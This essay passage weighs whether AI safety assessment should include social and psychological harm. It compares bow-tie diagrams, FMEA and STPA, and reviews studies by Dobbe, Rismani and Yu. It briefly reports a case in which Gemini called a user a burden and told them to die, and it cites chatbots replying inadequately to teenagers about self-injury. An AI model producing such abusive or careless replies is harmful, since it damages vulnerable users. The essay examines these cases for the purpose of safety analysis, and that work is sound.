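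Like Khlaaf, Nelson finds alignment inadequate, but Khlaaf objects that it leaves out the engineering, while Nelson finds its view of human values too limited. In a lecture at Oxford, she called alignment "much too narrow a response to the challenges that we face with AI", according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*.

### A bow-tie diagram for toxic output

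Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram for a chatbot that produces toxic text, to show that engineers could assess psychological harm with methods they already have. They cite a real case in which a user asked Google's Gemini about households headed by grandparents, and it called the user a burden on society and told them to die.

Analysts place causes to the left of the unwanted event and consequences to the right, with controls on each side, as in the earlier Character.AI example. In more detailed versions, they also note what could make each control fail.

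The middle column below follows the York team's diagram, except for the last row, which is invented. The right-hand column applies the same steps to the hiring tool.

| Part of the diagram | Toxic chatbot | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted event | The chatbot produces toxic text. | The tool ranks women below equally qualified men. |
| Cause | Developers don't monitor the chatbot closely enough. | The company mostly promoted men in the past. |
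| Control before the event | Testers try harder to provoke toxic replies. | Testers submit matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. |
| Consequence | Users suffer minor or major psychological harm. | Fewer women get interviews. |
| Control after the event | The company limits how much each person can use the chatbot. | Recruiters also read a random sample of CVs from later pages. |
| What could make a control fail | Testers write only in English. | Busy recruiters skip the sample. |

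The diagram works about as well for the hiring tool as for the chatbot. This is awkward for the York team, because discrimination is one of their main examples of systemic harm. The diagram would work much less well for the voice assistant, because the unwanted event would be a language's decline over several decades, and most of the causes would have nothing to do with AI.

Neither column contains a likelihood. A bow-tie diagram helps people find missing controls, but someone must still estimate how often toxic text causes serious harm and decide how much is acceptable. The York team recognises that this will be difficult and suggests working with mental health professionals. They point out that when engineers began to assess environmental damage, they worked with outside experts. By the same reasoning, engineers could work with labour economists to assess hiring software.

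### Some social harm is easier to assess

"Systemic harm" covers some effects that are much easier to measure than others. Fearnley and colleagues summarise a taxonomy by Renee Shelby and co-authors, who reviewed the literature on algorithmic harm and sorted it into five themes. The examples and judgements in the table are not Shelby's.

| Theme | Example | How hard it is to assess |
|---|---|---|
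| Allocative harm: a group misses out on opportunities, resources or information | The hiring tool gives women fewer interviews. | Fairly easy: compare results for matched applicants. |
| Quality-of-service harm: a system fails more often for some groups | A chatbot misunderstands speakers of one dialect. | Fairly easy: compare error rates. |
| Representational harm: a system reinforces a group's low status | An image generator draws nurses as women and surgeons as men. | Mixed: counting images is easy, but measuring their effect on people is hard. |
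| Interpersonal harm: a system damages relationships, privacy or people's control over their lives | An app reveals someone's pregnancy to her family. | Mixed: a leak is easy to identify, but a gradual loss of control isn't. |
| Social system harm: a system damages society at large | Voters stop trusting any recording of a politician. | Very hard: there are many other causes, and the effect may take years. |

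The York team's premise is convincing for the last row and weak for the first two. Gao and colleagues' study of hiring, for example, could detect a gap of 0.18 percentage points between men and women. This kind of discrimination is harder to evaluate than to measure, because engineers accept some risk of injury, whereas discrimination law generally doesn't set a tolerable rate.

How easy a harm is to assess also depends on the system. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without first specifying where people will use it, because it has too many possible uses. She recommends assessing each use separately, since a self-driving car that is safe on a clear motorway, for example, may not be safe in a snowy city. Assessing a hiring tool for discrimination may therefore be easier than assessing a general chatbot for physical injury.

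Khlaaf also says that estimating the likelihood of harm from AI is an unsolved problem, and she doesn't limit this to social harm. One of her examples is a skin cancer detection program that developers trained on too few images of darker skin, so it may misclassify some patients' cancers as harmless. This is discrimination as well as a physical danger, and engineers would have trouble estimating its probability precisely. If that difficulty were enough to exclude a harm from safety, much of the physical harm from AI would also be excluded.

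### Methods from safety engineering

Engineers have two well-known methods that researchers have tried on social harm. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works through each function of a system and considers how it could fail. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

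For the hiring tool, analysts might give lower rankings for women a severity of 7, an occurrence of 9 and a difficulty of 8, for a total of 504. Slow loading might get 2 × 5 × 1 = 10. (Rismani and colleagues, whose studies appear below, describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely to detect, which would give easily detected failures a higher priority.)

FMEA is designed to find failures, but the tool ranks applicants as specified, so analysts would notice the bias only if they counted equal treatment as one of the tool's functions. Khlaaf adds that engineers developed methods like FMEA for hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, so an occurrence score for software is largely a guess.

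System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts with what people want to avoid losing and doesn't require a failure. For the hiring tool it might go like this:

1. Choose the losses to prevent. The analysts ask the people affected what matters to them. One loss is that qualified women miss interviews because of their sex.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get. The tool orders the CVs, recruiters choose whom to interview, and managers supervise the recruiters. Managers see how quickly recruiters fill each job, but not who never got an interview.
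3. Look for unsafe control actions, including actions that someone fails to take or takes at the wrong time. Recruiters stop reading after page one, and managers never compare results for men and women.
4. Work out why these might happen. Recruiters have ten minutes for each vacancy and assume that anyone on page two is weak.

The company could then require managers to compare interview rates every month and suspend the ranking if they find a gap they can't explain, without first estimating the probability of discrimination. STPA therefore avoids part of the York team's objection about analysis, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

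### Evidence that the methods work

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, several of which support this approach. One is that people may understand safety better through limits on a system's behavior than through probabilities. Another is that engineers should look for hazards in the whole system instead of in its components.

Predictive policing shows why the second lesson matters. Suppose developers adjust a model so that its crime forecasts meet a mathematical test of fairness. If officers still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the next version of the model will learn from those arrests. To find this loop, analysts would have to examine the police and the source of the data as well as the model.

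Dobbe also examines the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In system safety, a controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of what it controls. The authorities based decisions on illegitimate data, had no safeguards and didn't know what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that if analysts had included families' finances and health in their model, they would have seen the need for safeguards, such as a proper way to contest an accusation.

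This is plausible, but hazards are easier to find after a scandal than before one. Dobbe himself warns against assuming that engineers can apply these methods to AI straightforwardly. He also notes that the methods can reinforce existing power relationships, because whoever draws the diagram decides whose losses to include. He therefore wants vulnerable people to take part in the design.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about FMEA and STPA. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewers first asked about current practice, then introduced the two methods and recorded first reactions.

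The results suggest that both methods could give companies a useful structure for assessing social and ethical risks, which they currently handle inconsistently. But practitioners also expected serious difficulty fitting the methods into a fast-moving industry. In an earlier study that Rismani and colleagues discuss, Martelaro and others interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, partly because teams lacked incentives to use them.

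First reactions can show whether practitioners find a method promising, but not whether it prevents harm. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), by some of the same researchers, goes further by applying both methods to the development of text-to-image programs at three scopes, for a total of six analyses. For each scope, the researchers checked whether the problems they found could lead to social and ethical risks, and whether any were missing from existing research and news reports.

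Both methods turned up social and ethical risks, although engineers had not designed the methods for that purpose. This is direct evidence against the view that social harm can never be identified, but it is only a proof of concept. The researchers relied on what people told them in interviews and workshops, and none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also did not follow the products to see which risks turned into harm.

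### Whether psychological harm is easier to assess

Psychological harm is in some ways easier to assess than harm to democracy. It happens to particular people, doctors can diagnose the serious forms, and psychologists have questionnaires for measuring distress. No standard questionnaire gives engineers a usable number for the health of a democracy.

But some of the York team's own examples look much like systemic harm. One concerns Dora, an automated assistant that interviews patients by telephone for Britain's health service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner and then make mistakes that injure patients. The burnout builds up slowly and depends on staffing and management as well as the software. Fearnley and colleagues give the same features as reasons for leaving systemic harm out.

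In a recent attempt to measure psychological risk, Yu and colleagues built a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They combined the chatbots' scores with estimates of how common each problem is and how many teenagers seek mental health advice from chatbots. They estimate that ChatGPT shows too little empathy or understanding in about 100,000 conversations a month about self-injury without suicidal intent.

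They also compared models on conversations about suicide attempts. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%, but the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as high because an estimated 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and only 3% use Claude.

Such figures could help a health department decide which product to examine first. But Yu and colleagues say they do not estimate the probability of harm or the number of teenagers harmed. A language model scored the replies, and its scores exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30. Even with perfect scoring, we would not know how many teenagers become more depressed after an unhelpful reply, or how many would have felt no better after a good one.

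Psychological harm is therefore probably easier to assess than the decline of a language, but often harder than discrimination by a hiring tool. If safety should cover only what engineers can assess, its boundary should not fall between psychological and social harm, because that would exclude some social harms they can measure fairly well and include some psychological harms they can't.

### What each side would have to show

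The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, whereas Fearnley and colleagues define what engineers should assess before they call a system safe. Someone could accept both, just as road safety research includes town planning and drinking habits even though a crash test covers only the car.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "safety" should cover, not about values. Both sides want to prevent discrimination, but the York team classes discrimination under ethical AI rather than safety. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* likewise finds considerable overlap in what the different groups want from AI, despite past conflict over priorities and solutions.

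The researchers disagree more about who should do the work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want research on social and catastrophic harm to appear at the same conferences. The York team would keep safety a distinct discipline with a limited list of harms, but with more help from psychologists. Lazar and Nelson's argument supports mixed teams even for physical harm, because incentives and management can cause injuries too.

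To make their case, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have to show that combined teams prevent more harm in total than separate ones. Their thought experiment can't show this, because it assumes that the combined community sets its priorities well. A researcher could compare companies before and after they merged their teams, and check whether the merged teams found problems like the hiring tool's bias sooner without missing dangerous capabilities more often.

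Fearnley and colleagues would have to show that psychological harm suits safety assessment better than the social harm they exclude. They could ask several independent teams to assess the same chatbot and the same hiring tool. If the teams agreed closely about the chatbot's psychological risks but not about the tool's discrimination, that would support the boundary Fearnley and colleagues draw. The opposite result would be strong evidence against it.

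People who want engineers to assess every kind of social harm have the hardest task. They would need to predict slow harms, such as a loss of trust in elections, and show that their predictions are better than guesses. They would also need an acceptable way to decide how much of each harm to tolerate.
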